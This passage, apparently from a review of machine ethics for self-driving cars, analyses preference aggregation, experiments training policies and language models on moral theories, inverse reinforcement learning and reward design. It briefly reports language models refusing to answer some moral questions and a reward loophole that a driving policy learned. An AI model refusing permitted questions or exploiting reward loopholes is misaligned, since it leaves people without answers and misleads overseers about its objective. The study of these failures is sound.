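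If the two groups conflict more directly, with arrows 150° apart, most of the minority's arrow points against the majority's and cancels part of it. The average is then 38.3° from the majority's arrow, which is 38.3/150, or about 26%, of the way to the minority's. The minority therefore has the least influence on the policy when it disagrees most strongly.

That assumes everyone answers honestly. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always misreport its weights so that the average equals its true preferences, whatever the minority reports. In the example at right angles, the majority would report roughly (0.75, −0.67), as if it liked steering danger onto people. The majority then wins every dispute, and the outcome is stable because the minority can't do better by changing its own report. With a 40% minority, a stable outcome exists only if the groups are less than about 138°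 apart. At 150° there is none, and each group always has a reason to change its answers again.

According to Feffer and his co-authors, people can answer strategically without conspiring, as long as they know which way the average leans and how large the groups are. Moral Machine users knew neither and had little reason to think their answers would ever control a car, so strategic answers probably did not distort that data much. If a government announced that a survey would set a binding policy, motoring and cycling organisations would have an obvious reason to tell their members how to answer.

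The alternatives all have drawbacks. One alternative is to take the median of each weight separately. Nobody gains by lying in this two-group setting, but the median weights in the example are 1 for harm and 0 for steering, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

Another option is *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and adopts their weights. Nobody gains by lying, and the minority gets exactly 40% of the influence in expectation. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else's views. For a fleet of cars, the timing of the draw also matters. A single draw would give the deontologists a 40% chance of setting the policy for every car. A new draw for each emergency would give both groups their share over time, but cars would respond differently to identical emergencies and the fleet would follow no theory consistently.

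Feffer and colleagues are more hopeful about letting people argue before they vote. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, also supports this approach. Discussion brought out aspects of people's reasoning that surveys often miss, and the study suggests combining discussion with citizens' assemblies. However, deliberation is slow, and only a few people can take part. The group may also fail to agree, in which case it still needs a voting rule.

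Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, give minorities a veto instead. Under one of their rules, a group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. For a group with 40% of the population, that share must be more than 60% of the full list. In the running example, suppose the deontologists rank the manoeuvres A, C, B and the utilitarians rank them B, C, A, and each group disapproves of its last choice. The deontologists can block B, the swerve, because they prefer two of the three options (67%) to it. The utilitarians can likewise block A, braking in lane, which leaves only C, the barrier.

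This protects the minority much better than averaging does, but the protection depends on how someone draws up the list of options. If the list contains ten versions of the swerve, the deontologists prefer only two of the twelve options to any swerve, and they lose their veto. The rule can also block a compromise that a large group disapproves of, or leave several options unblocked, so engineers would still need a way to choose among the rest.

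### A coherent ranking that nobody holds

Averaging weights always produces a coherent ranking, because it gives every option a single number. Coherence is harder to get from yes-or-no votes. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed this in 2002, in a result that founded the field of *judgment aggregation*, which studies how groups can combine their members' views on logically connected questions. Suppose three engineers vote on a swerve:

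| | Would swerving reduce total harm? | If it would, should the car swerve? | Should the car swerve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deontologist | Yes | No | No |
| Utilitarian who disputes the forecast | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each engineer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. For questions connected like these, no procedure can let each person hold any consistent set of views, treat everyone equally, decide each question by the same method from the votes on that question alone, and always reach complete and consistent answers.

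Averaging avoids this problem because it does not decide each question separately. What the car does in one emergency depends on weights inferred from people's answers about many others. However, the resulting policy may not match anyone's theory. With average weights of 0.6 for harm and 0.4 for steering, and a choice only between braking in lane and swerving, the car swerves if this prevents more than 0.67 units of expected harm. In the running example, swerving prevents 0.4 units, so the car brakes, and the utilitarians object. With five pedestrians in the road instead of two, swerving prevents 1.6 units, so the car swerves, and the deontologists object. Both groups are consistent, and so is the car's policy, but it reflects a moderate theory that no one in the population holds.

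If the barrier is also an option, the same weights can favor it even though neither group ranks it first. The calculation is the same as for expected choiceworthiness, with population shares in place of credences. Giving both arrows the same length determines how much a unit of value in one theory counts against a unit in the other.

A team that wants its car to follow a moral theory that somebody holds could vote on the premises and deduce from them what the car should do. The three engineers would then program the car to swerve whenever it forecasts that swerving will cause less harm, as a utilitarian would. They would have to accept the swerve in this case, even though two of them oppose it. If they voted directly on the manoeuvre, they would reject the swerve, so choosing what to vote on is partly a moral decision.

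### Views that pairs of outcomes cannot reveal

All these methods start from choices between two outcomes. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that such choices can leave out important parts of one person's view. A person may hold several priorities at once, such as saving the most lives and protecting family. A forced choice can come out close to 50:50 either because strong priorities conflict or because the person doesn't care at all. The standard models give both cases a score difference of zero, so they cannot distinguish someone torn between two moral theories from someone with no opinion. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, but Flanigan and Si have not yet shown this reduction with real respondents.

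Some priorities also concern the whole policy. The society described earlier would accept a car that favours its passenger in both emergencies, or the pedestrian in both, but not one that favours the passenger in one and the pedestrian in the other. A person who holds this view has no reason to prefer either answer when asked about one emergency alone, because the right answer depends on what the car does in the other. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority is balanced in this way, people who hold it answer exactly like people who don't, so no number of comparisons can reveal it. Equal treatment, proportional sharing of harm and concern for the worst-off can all take this form.

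The proof assumes that people give equal weight to every possible version of the rest of the policy. Real respondents may guess how the car behaves in other situations, and their answers would then contain some trace of the priority, probably distorted. Either way, requiring a car to apply one theory consistently is a requirement on the whole policy. Flanigan and Si propose asking people for such priorities directly, in words or through structured questions, and using them to interpret the comparisons.

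## Experiments that train or prompt a model to follow one theory

A policy trained on a score fitted to people's choices may learn to do something other than what the score favours. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on human judgements about emergencies and checked how often it did what utilitarianism requires. When braking cannot prevent a collision, their network overrides the car's normal driving software and chooses whether to keep course, swerve left or swerve right.

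### Two raters and 200 emergencies

The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and described each with 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. They used 160 for training and 40 for testing. A codebook listed the correct answer to each scenario under each of two theories. The "utilitarian" answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which means keeping course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. The "Kantian" answer is always to keep course.

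Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied these theories, provided the human feedback by picking the more ethically appropriate trajectory in each pair of simulated trajectories. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, then trained the policy by reinforcement learning for 2 million steps. The reward model supplied 70% of the policy's reward, and fixed safety rules supplied the rest. The researchers also trained a comparison policy without human feedback, using a reward calculated directly from the simulated situation.

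The policy chose the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of the test cases when trained with human feedback, compared with a peak accuracy of 90.3% without it. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm, even when redirecting it would have hurt fewer people, and that the policy learned this preference faithfully. They link the preference to omission bias and infer that a machine trained on human feedback learns the ethics people practice rather than the theories philosophers define.

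### Did the raters reward self-sacrifice?

The policy's behaviour fits this explanation poorly. Across the 200 scenarios it sometimes swerved right but never left, although swerving left was correct in half of them. Someone with an omission bias would object to swerving in either direction. The raters may have disliked left swerves in particular, perhaps because these lead into oncoming traffic in countries that drive on the right, but that would not be an omission bias.

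The policy's score of 42.5% is 17 correct answers out of 40, below the 50% that always swerving left would score over the full set. If left was also the right answer in half of the test cases, the policy got 17 of the other 20 right. On that assumption, it behaved like a fairly good utilitarian that had lost one of its three actions, swerving left, rather than like someone with different values.

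A car can sacrifice its passengers only by hitting whatever lies in the direction it takes, because self-sacrifice is not a separate action. The utilitarian answer counts only pedestrians, so in the running example it would prefer steering into the barrier (C), which hits no pedestrians, to braking in lane (A). A rater who favoured self-sacrifice would therefore usually agree with the utilitarian answer. The rater would disagree only if they favoured a trajectory that sacrificed the passengers and still hit more pedestrians than necessary.

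A fault in training could explain the result without any unusual preference. A policy that has almost stopped taking an action gets almost no further information about it, so an early mistake in the reward model about left swerves could have become permanent. The reward model had little data to correct such a mistake. It updated once every 50 rounds, on 32 comparisons each time. If a round means one batch of 2,048 decisions, it updated about 19 times in the whole run. In one caption, Mbrice and colleagues blame a reward model that overfitted "human preference noise", which conflicts with their claim that the policy learned the raters' preferences faithfully.

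The simplest check would be to count how often the raters preferred the trajectory that hit fewer pedestrians, but the paper doesn't give that count. Another check would be to replace the raters with a program that always prefers that trajectory. If the policy then learned to swerve left, the likely cause of the failure would be the raters' preferences, and if it still never swerved left, the likely cause would be the training method.

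The 90.3% figure is also a problem, because no whole number of correct answers out of 40, 160 or 200 produces it. It may be an average over many decisions during training, whereas 42.5% is a score on unseen cases. The two policies probably differ, because the comparison policy used the three actions in roughly the right proportions over all 200 scenarios. But its training reward must have largely matched the utilitarian answers for it to score so highly. The experiment therefore compares a policy trained on something close to the marking scheme with one trained on the answers of two raters who were not asked which trajectory was more utilitarian.

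The Kantian half of the experiment involves no learning about emergencies, since a network that ignored its input would score 100%. Mbrice and colleagues say so, and use this half only to check that the training runs properly. The check is weak because a system that can learn one constant answer may still be unable to learn an answer that depends on the scenario.

Their Kantian label also conflicts with the Kantian penalty they wrote, which they left off by default. The penalty subtracts 100 only when the car swerves and hits a pedestrian, so a swerve into an empty lane is not penalised, yet it is labelled wrong. Under the label, the car in the running example must brake in lane (A), while the penalty would also permit the barrier (C). Neither matches Kant's ban on treating people merely as means, since the penalty applies to anyone the swerve hits, whether or not the plan depends on hitting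 them.

Whatever went wrong with the left swerves, they are right that feedback from untrained raters is a poor way to teach a policy one particular theory. The raters' judgements of what is appropriate will match utilitarianism only if the raters judge as utilitarians would.

### Stating the objective instead of inferring it

The "ethical" and "selfish" training modes mentioned in the first section belong to EthicAR, a system that works from a written objective. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) separate the moral part of that objective from the rest. The policy earns reward for speed, progress, smoothness and arriving, and loses it for crashing or leaving the road. A separate cost measures risk. In ethical mode, this cost consists of the Munich planner's terms for total risk, equality and worst harm, while in selfish mode it covers only the risk to the car itself.

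The policy has to maximise its reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. The training method multiplies the cost by a factor and subtracts the product from the reward. The factor rises while the expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, so nobody has to decide in advance how much reward a unit of risk is worth.

Li and Okhrin trained the system in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. Risk in such data is close to zero at most moments, with occasional spikes, so the training method replays the most informative moments more often, and the network has a memory of recent events. To test whether these features mattered, they also trained versions without them, and another version that subtracted a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. The table gives the average risk to other road users, using the strictest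 cost limit (0.6) for versions that have one.

| Version | Ethical cost | Selfish cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.071 | 0.099 |
| Without the extra replay | 0.165 | 0.154 |
| Without the memory | 0.213 | 0.158 |
| Cost subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.164 |

A policy with no risk cost scored 0.398. As in the Munich simulations, including any risk cost made more difference than whose risk it counted. In the full system, the risk to others was 28% lower with the ethical cost than with the selfish one. That is weak evidence of a real difference, because the two averages were only 0.028 apart and each version's results varied by about 0.07. The ethical version also exposed its own car to less risk (0.029 against 0.041). Li and Okhrin attribute this to the car giving others room and so getting into fewer dangerous situations itself. At the loosest limit, however, the selfish version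 protected its own car better. The comparison is also inexact, because the two costs add up different quantities and the same limit may be stricter for one than for the other.

In one test scene, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The full system in ethical mode stayed behind the cyclist. The policy with no risk cost and the versions without the extra replay or the memory tried to overtake through a small gap.

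The table shows that a policy may not follow its objective even when that objective is written down. In the two versions that lacked a training feature, the ethical cost led to more risk for other people than the selfish cost did, which nobody could have predicted from the formula. Still, a written cost can be inspected before training and used as a standard to test against afterwards. Li and Okhrin could see that the weaker versions had failed because they knew what those versions were supposed to minimise. A reward model fitted to raters' choices provides no such standard unless someone writes one separately, as Mbrice and colleagues did with their codebook.

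EthicAR's ethical cost, like the Munich planner's, is a blend rather than a single theory. The limit on that cost is not a moral constraint, because it applies to an expected total. The policy can therefore impose a high risk on one person if it drives carefully enough the rest of the time. The scenarios came from recorded traffic, in which a careful car can usually avoid a collision, so they provide little evidence about whom the policy would endanger if a collision were unavoidable.

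### Training a language model on a theory

Some driving systems now use language models to reason about a scene. An engineer could tell such a model which theory to follow, or train it on worked examples. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tried both with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. Prompts that described GPT-4o as self-interested, or as balancing self-interest with Kantian concerns, did not make it respond consistently to incentives in economic games.

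They then *fine-tuned* it, meaning that they continued its training on new examples. Each example was a solved version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. One version of the model learned from 400 examples that maximise the player's own payoff. Another learned from 400 that maximise

U = 0.5 · (own payoff, given what the other player will probably do) + 0.5 · (own payoff if the other player acted the same way)

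The second half of the sum represents Kant's formula of universal law.

The researchers then asked both versions and the original GPT-4o some of Bonnefon and colleagues' crash questions, in 200 separate sessions per model. In every session, all three models answered that the moral choice was to swerve and kill the passenger to save ten pedestrians. The version trained on Kant's formula therefore gave the opposite answer to the one that Mbrice and colleagues' Kantian label requires.

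The versions gave different answers about buying a car. The table gives their stated likelihood of buying each type, out of 100, for a scenario in which the buyer rides with a family member or a coworker and the car could hit 20 pedestrians.

| | Saves the most lives: family / coworker | Protects passengers: family / coworker |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 66 / 71 | 14 / 21 |
| Self-interested version | 20 / 88 | 0 / 1 |
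| Moral version | 66 / 67 | 7 / 2 |
| People | 27 / 37 | 46 / 41 |

Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning on games can produce stable preferences that carry over to crashes. The moral version's answers support that claim, since they barely depend on who is in the car, but the original model's answers were nearly as steady. The self-interested version's answers count against the claim, because a buyer who cared only about themselves would want the car that protects its passengers, and this version showed almost no interest in one. It also gave opposite answers to the same question in different sessions. Its score averaged 20 with a standard deviation of 40, which on a scale from 0 to 100 is possible only if it answered 100 in a fifth of the sessions and 0 in the rest.

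In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reason through 680 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions, as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. They treated its choices as the correct answers and used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, Qwen-3-4B, rewarding both its decision and its reasoning. On unseen scenarios, the smaller model's alignment score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, while virtue ethics was harder to teach.

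This is better evidence than the crash questions gave that a model can learn a theory from examples and apply it to new cases, but the scores are hard to interpret. They measure how well the model matches one theory relative to the others, and they depend on a setting called the temperature. Suppose a model matches the utilitarian answers 90% of the time and those of each of the other two theories 60% of the time. Its utilitarian score would be 0.91 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.40 at a temperature of 1. The test also has a baseline problem like the one with left swerves. The deontological answer was the first of the two actions in about 75% of the test scenarios, so a model that always picked the first would look quite deontological. Another language model wrote the answers, so any mistakes it made about Kant or Mill became part of the standard.

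In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one version of GPT-4o on deontological principles and another on utilitarian ones. A validation study confirmed that each reliably responded in line with its principles. To study how the versions affected the people who talked to them, the first experiment had 124 participants discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one version or the other. Among those who talked to the deontological version, the average score for deontological inclination rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and was still 0.37 two weeks later. Among those who talked to the utilitarian version, the average score for utilitarian inclination rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and was 0.44 after two weeks.

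This result complicates the collection of human feedback. If raters have discussed similar dilemmas with an assistant that argues for one theory, their choices will partly reflect that theory. A reward model fitted to those choices would reflect it too, and engineers could mistake the assistant's influence for public opinion.

### Agreeing with people and following a theory

A language model's answers can also move closer to the public's without becoming any more consistent with a theory. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas each. He calculated the same nine effects for each model that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people, such as the preference for the young or for staying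 on course. He then measured the distance D between the model's nine numbers and the human ones. With S as the number of parameters, the results roughly follow

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer to the human average, and halving the distance requires a model about 1,000 times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially among smaller models. Size explained only half of the variation, and Takemoto had to use published size estimates for the commercial models.

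A small distance from the human average does not mean that a model follows a moral theory, because the human average does not follow one. A strict utilitarian who counted every life equally would show no preference for the young. The human effect for age is 0.49, so that utilitarian would have a distance of at least 0.49 from that factor alone. A model that followed utilitarianism perfectly would score badly on this test, and the scaling trend could make larger models less utilitarian in this strict sense. Takemoto also found that larger models differ less from one another, which makes the choice of model less important but does not show whether any one model applies the same principle in every case.

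### Reasons and choices

Language models also state reasons, which might seem to reveal their theory more directly than their choices do. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave many models 640 crash dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and asked them to explain their decisions. Another model sorted the explanations into 16 types of reason. The researchers classed eight as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or protecting people who will contribute more, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone equally or obeying the law. A model's score is its share of consequentialist reasons minus its share of deontological ones.

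When models reasoned before deciding, their explanations were split almost evenly between utilitarian and deontological reasons, with an average score of 0.05. When they decided first and explained afterwards, the average was 0.23, which is more utilitarian. Yet reasoning first made them save the larger group more often, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 means always, compared with 0.64 when they decided first. Judging the models' moral theory by their explanations would therefore suggest that reasoning first made them more deontological, even though their choices became more utilitarian.

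Every model gave more deontological reasons when the two groups were the same size and more consequentialist reasons when the sizes differed, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Samway and colleagues interpret this as models switching theories to suit the situation. But a single theory could produce the same pattern. A utilitarian who values all lives equally has no reason to prefer either person when choosing between two. They might say that both lives matter equally, or suggest choosing at random, and the classification treats both reasons as deontological. The models' choices give this reading some support, since models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group more often.

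Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons could belong to either theory, and that the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer. A driving system's fluent deontological explanation of a manoeuvre is therefore weak evidence that the system would respect a constraint next time. Testing its choices in cases where respecting the constraint would cause more total harm would provide much stronger evidence.

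### Asking the same question in other words

A model that follows a theory should give the same verdict on a case regardless of its wording. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to the trolley and footbridge cases. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with several wordings. GPT-4o had seemed less utilitarian about the trolley largely because it refused to answer questions of the form "Should I…?". When Himmelreich asked instead whether the act was morally permissible, all four models he tested tended to give utilitarian answers. On the footbridge case, the reasoning models remained more utilitarian, though they often refused to answer or gave other answers.

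Himmelreich concludes that tests with a single prompt are unreliable. Refusals are a particular problem for research on cars because a car, unlike a chatbot, can't avoid the dilemma by declining to choose. It will do whatever its default is, and someone has to decide what that default should be.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions between models' answers under the same theory. They wrote four everyday dilemmas and worded each one three ways in the style of each theory. They had three small models answer, translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. On average, 25% of pairs conflicted under deontology and 22% under utilitarianism. The highest rate was 78%, under deontology, for a dilemma about lying to a mother with dementia who has forgotten that her husband is dead.

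These rates probably overstate the inconsistency. The 78% figure is seven pairs out of nine, and the wordings were not equivalent. One told the model that lying would violate a universal duty of truthfulness, while another said that telling the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. A careful deontologist might answer the two differently, since they appeal to different duties. Nokhiz and colleagues also counted one pair as conflicting because its logical statements "do not completely align", which is weaker than a contradiction. The prompts never named a theory for the models to apply, so the experiment mainly measured how easily a leading question sways a small model. That is still a concern for a driving system that gets its description of a scene from other software, because the wording could affect the manoeuvre.

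A model's moral judgments can depend on whether it answers alone or in a group, as well as on the wording of the prompt. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), copies of the same model discussed dilemmas in twos and threes over several rounds. All six models tested were more willing in groups than alone to accept harming one person for the benefit of many, although GPT-4.1 showed this shift only in groups of three. The shift appeared in dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as by pushing them, but not in those about causing harm through a mechanism such as a switch. A swerving car is closer to the switch, so the finding gives little reason to expect group discussion to change a collision policy in this way. Engineers would still need to repeat their tests if they tested one model on its own and then let several confer before choosing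 a manoeuvre.

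## What driving records and driving rewards teach a policy

The examples in the previous section were emergencies and dilemmas that researchers had written. Driving software learns mostly from ordinary traffic, either by imitating recorded drivers or by earning a reward for driving well. What it does when a collision is unavoidable depends on what this training happened to teach it.

### Few recordings contain a serious crash

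Crashes in the United States killed an estimated 16,750 people between January and June 2026, according to the NHTSA press release *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. In *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, Potter gives the rate as 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or about one every 158 million kilometres.

SHRP 2, the largest study to put cameras and sensors in volunteers' own cars, recorded about 3,500 Americans over 35 million miles. At the 2026 rate, that much driving would cause about 0.36 deaths. *Crashing Left vs. Right* (Friedrich, Elias and Hunter, 2017) counts 1,465 crashes in the data, but SHRP 2 defines a crash as any contact with an object or any time a tyre leaves the road. About two thirds of these crashes involved no other road user, no animal and no obstacle except perhaps a kerb or barrier.

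A manufacturer with a large fleet can record much more. Ten billion miles of average American driving would include about 100 deaths. But few of those deaths would involve a driver choosing whom to endanger. A driver who falls asleep and leaves the road, for example, makes no such choice.

### Braking by reflex

Near-crashes are more common than crashes, and they show how people react when they have almost no time. Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes*, studied 286 emergencies, all but eight of them near-crashes, in which a volunteer was closing in on the car ahead. Drivers braked in 255 cases and steered in 31, although they had a feasible escape path in 180.

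A statistical model predicted which of the two a driver would do with about 96% accuracy, compared with 89% for always guessing that they would brake. The most important features were the length and angle of the driver's last glance, how long they had watched the road since, when they noticed and reacted to the threat, how critical the threat was by then, and whether they could escape into the next lane. Almost all of these concern attention and timing. However, Sarkar and colleagues excluded events involving pedestrians, cyclists and heavy vehicles, so their data could hardly show whether drivers consider who would be hurt.

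*A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) summarises older experiments and accident studies that found the same reluctance to steer, and also found that steering, with or without braking, was usually the better way to avoid the obstacle. Some analyses of police data suggest that most drivers in crashes do nothing (68% in one analysis). Sarkar and his co-authors doubt this, because such data rely on witnesses and skid marks and often leave the driver's response unknown.

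Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a model that reproduces much of this behaviour. The simulated driver keeps to its current plan until the accumulated evidence that the plan is failing passes a threshold, then compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best. It prefers plans that keep up speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, keep a safety margin, and avoid collisions or at least reduce the impact speed, but none of these preferences concerns who gets hurt. With settings fitted to two kinds of emergency, the model also matched human behaviour in a third. Each emergency involved only one other vehicle, so these results don't show that people would ignore the difference between a cyclist and a lorry.

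A driver can brake in lane without holding any view about whether it is acceptable to endanger others by swerving. A policy that imitates such drivers will probably brake in lane too, and an observer could easily describe it as deontological. The policy would also copy human delays. In one simulated run at 15 metres per second, the driver model took 0.6 seconds to detect that the car ahead was braking, and its own car travelled 9 metres in that time.

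### Different theories, identical driving

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded driving. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is an attempt to infer the drivers' reasons by finding a reward function under which that driving would be optimal. An engineer might hope that this reward would contain the drivers' moral priorities, so that a car could apply them in emergencies nobody had recorded.

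Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the main obstacle, which they call degeneracy. A large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition that such a reward has to meet. For every state *s* and every alternative action *a*,

Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*\*) · V(*s′*) ≥ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · V(*s′*)

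Here *a*\* is the driver's own action, P is the probability that an action leads to the next state *s′*, and V(*s′*) is the total future reward from *s′* if the driver carries on as before. A reward of zero everywhere makes both sides zero, so it fits any driver's behaviour. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives. This selects one reward but gives no evidence that the driver was acting on it.

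Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much about a reward remains undetermined even with unlimited data. If drivers always act optimally, recordings show which actions are best in the states the drivers visit, so two rewards that agree on the best actions in all of those states produce the same recordings. In states the drivers never visit, the learned reward is effectively unconstrained, except that it must not make going there attractive. An algorithm could learn a reward that gives a bonus for hitting a cyclist, provided the reward also penalized the approach to such emergencies heavily enough that no driver would seek one out.

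Suppose a utilitarian reward is changed only to forbid steering more than a 0.05 chance of injury onto anyone. No routine manoeuvre comes near that limit, so the original and changed rewards lead to the same driving on every ordinary journey, and no number of these journeys would help to tell them apart.

Routine driving can still rule out some theories, because it involves small risks. Suppose a recording shows a driver moving over to pass a cyclist, which lowers the cyclist's expected harm by 3 in 10 million and raises that of people in oncoming cars by 1 in 10 million. A strict ban on steering any risk towards anyone would forbid this, so the recording counts against the ban. It also limits the finite penalty *k* from the first section, which applies whenever steering gets someone hurt. If a collision would do a harm of 1, moving over is worthwhile only if 1 + *k* is less than 3, so *k*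 must be below 2. In the running example, however, the choice between braking in lane (A) and swerving towards the cyclist (B) depends on whether *k* is above 0.8, which this recording does not determine.

Drivers almost certainly don't weigh such risks, since nobody can perceive a difference of 1 in 10 million, and most people pass cyclists out of habit or as the law requires. More recordings of this kind therefore probably wouldn't narrow the range.

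### Rewarding outcomes or rewarding decisions

Recordings can also be consistent with both a reward for outcomes and a reward for decisions. Suppose a swerve has a 0.5 chance of hitting a cyclist. One reward gives −0.8 for a hit and 0 for a miss, while another gives −0.4 for every swerve, hit or miss. The expected reward for swerving is −0.4 in both cases. If braking scores −0.2 under both, a driver following either reward brakes.

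If better tyres reduce the chance of hitting the cyclist to 0.1, the expected values become −0.08 and −0.4. The first reward now favours the swerve and the second still favours braking. Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result for rewards that can depend on what happens next, as the first one here does. Wherever an action's consequences differ between training and use, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can assign that action any expected value. They suggest learning from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. Here, recordings from roads with different collision chances would distinguish the two rewards, as long as the drivers had the same priorities everywhere.

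Comparisons by raters are more informative than recordings because raters can judge emergencies that no driver has faced. If raters make errors in exactly the pattern that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, unlimited comparisons between all possible stretches of driving determine the reward for everything that could happen. The errors make this possible because their frequency shows how far apart two options are in reward, while comparisons without errors would show only how the options rank.

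When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them is not enough to determine which action is best. Suppose perfectly consistent raters say that hitting the cyclist is worse than hitting the barrier, which is worse than hitting nothing. Scores of −0.8, −0.5 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do scores of −2, −0.5 and 0. The first set favours the swerve (B), which has a 0.5 chance of hitting the cyclist, while the second favours the barrier (C). Real raters do make errors, but probably not in the exact pattern the formula requires, so the sizes of the fitted scores deserve less trust than their order.

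### Training a driving model in two stages

End-to-end driving models are often trained with imitation learning, then with reinforcement learning. The scores for reinforcement learning can come from a simulator, raters' comparisons or another model. A *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and text and produces driving actions, typically starts from a network already trained on a large collection of text and images.

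The first stage contains almost no examples of unavoidable harm. The policy could learn a rule about such harm in the second stage, but only if that stage includes these emergencies and the score depends on who is hurt and how badly. With a flat penalty for each crash, the policy would never choose the barrier (C) in the running example, because that crash is certain, even though its worst outcome is the least harmful of the options.

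A developer therefore has a collision policy even if it has no stated rule for unavoidable harm. If it does have a stated rule, it would need to show that its network follows it. Useful evidence would include the scoring formula, the emergencies used in training, and the network's choices in emergencies held out for testing. Describing the network's architecture and the amount of training data doesn't reveal the policy or show that the network follows a stated rule.

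### Eight checks on a driving reward

Many flaws in a reward can be found before training begins. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight checks for such flaws and applied them to 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of these in depth, usually with help from the original researchers.

| Check | Result |
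|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage particular behaviour instead of measuring outcomes? | 13 of 19 clearly did, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 tolerated more than the estimated crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old |
| Does it contain a loophole that a policy could learn? | One known case, a car that kept to the centre of a track |
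| Does it leave out something that matters? | No count |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 who described their process had done so |
| Is the published description incomplete? | 9 of 10 were |

Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a flaw, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. The counts in the second and third rows cover the nine rewards for which Knox and colleagues could calculate the necessary scores. One of the nine was for a racing video game, and they say it should not be judged by real-world safety standards. The rewards also came from academic projects from 2020 or earlier, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the rewards companies use in 2026, though the checks still apply.

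The third check is easy to work through. Suppose a completed trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs C. If the chance of a crash is *q*, setting off is worth

100 · (1 − *q*) − C · *q*

This is positive whenever *q* is below 100/(100 + C). With C at 100, the policy drives instead of staying parked at any crash chance up to one in two. To lower the limit to one in a million, C has to be about 100 million. For 10-mile trips, the American fatality rate is about one death per 9.8 million trips, so the penalty for a death would have to be about 980 million for the policy to stay parked at any higher risk.

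The limit shows which trips earn a higher reward than not going. It doesn't predict how the car will drive, since a safer trip still earns more than a more dangerous one. Designers have a practical reason to keep the penalty C low: an untrained policy that loses 100 million points in its first crash may learn never to move. Knox and his co-authors suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

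They also consider expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20, it would be acceptable under a reward on this scale even with a 1 in 580,000 chance of killing someone, which is about 17 times the average American risk over 10 miles. A utilitarian might correct the dollar values. Someone who believes in constraints would object that no amount of convenience for a passenger should justify a stranger's death.

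### When a moral rule fails the first check

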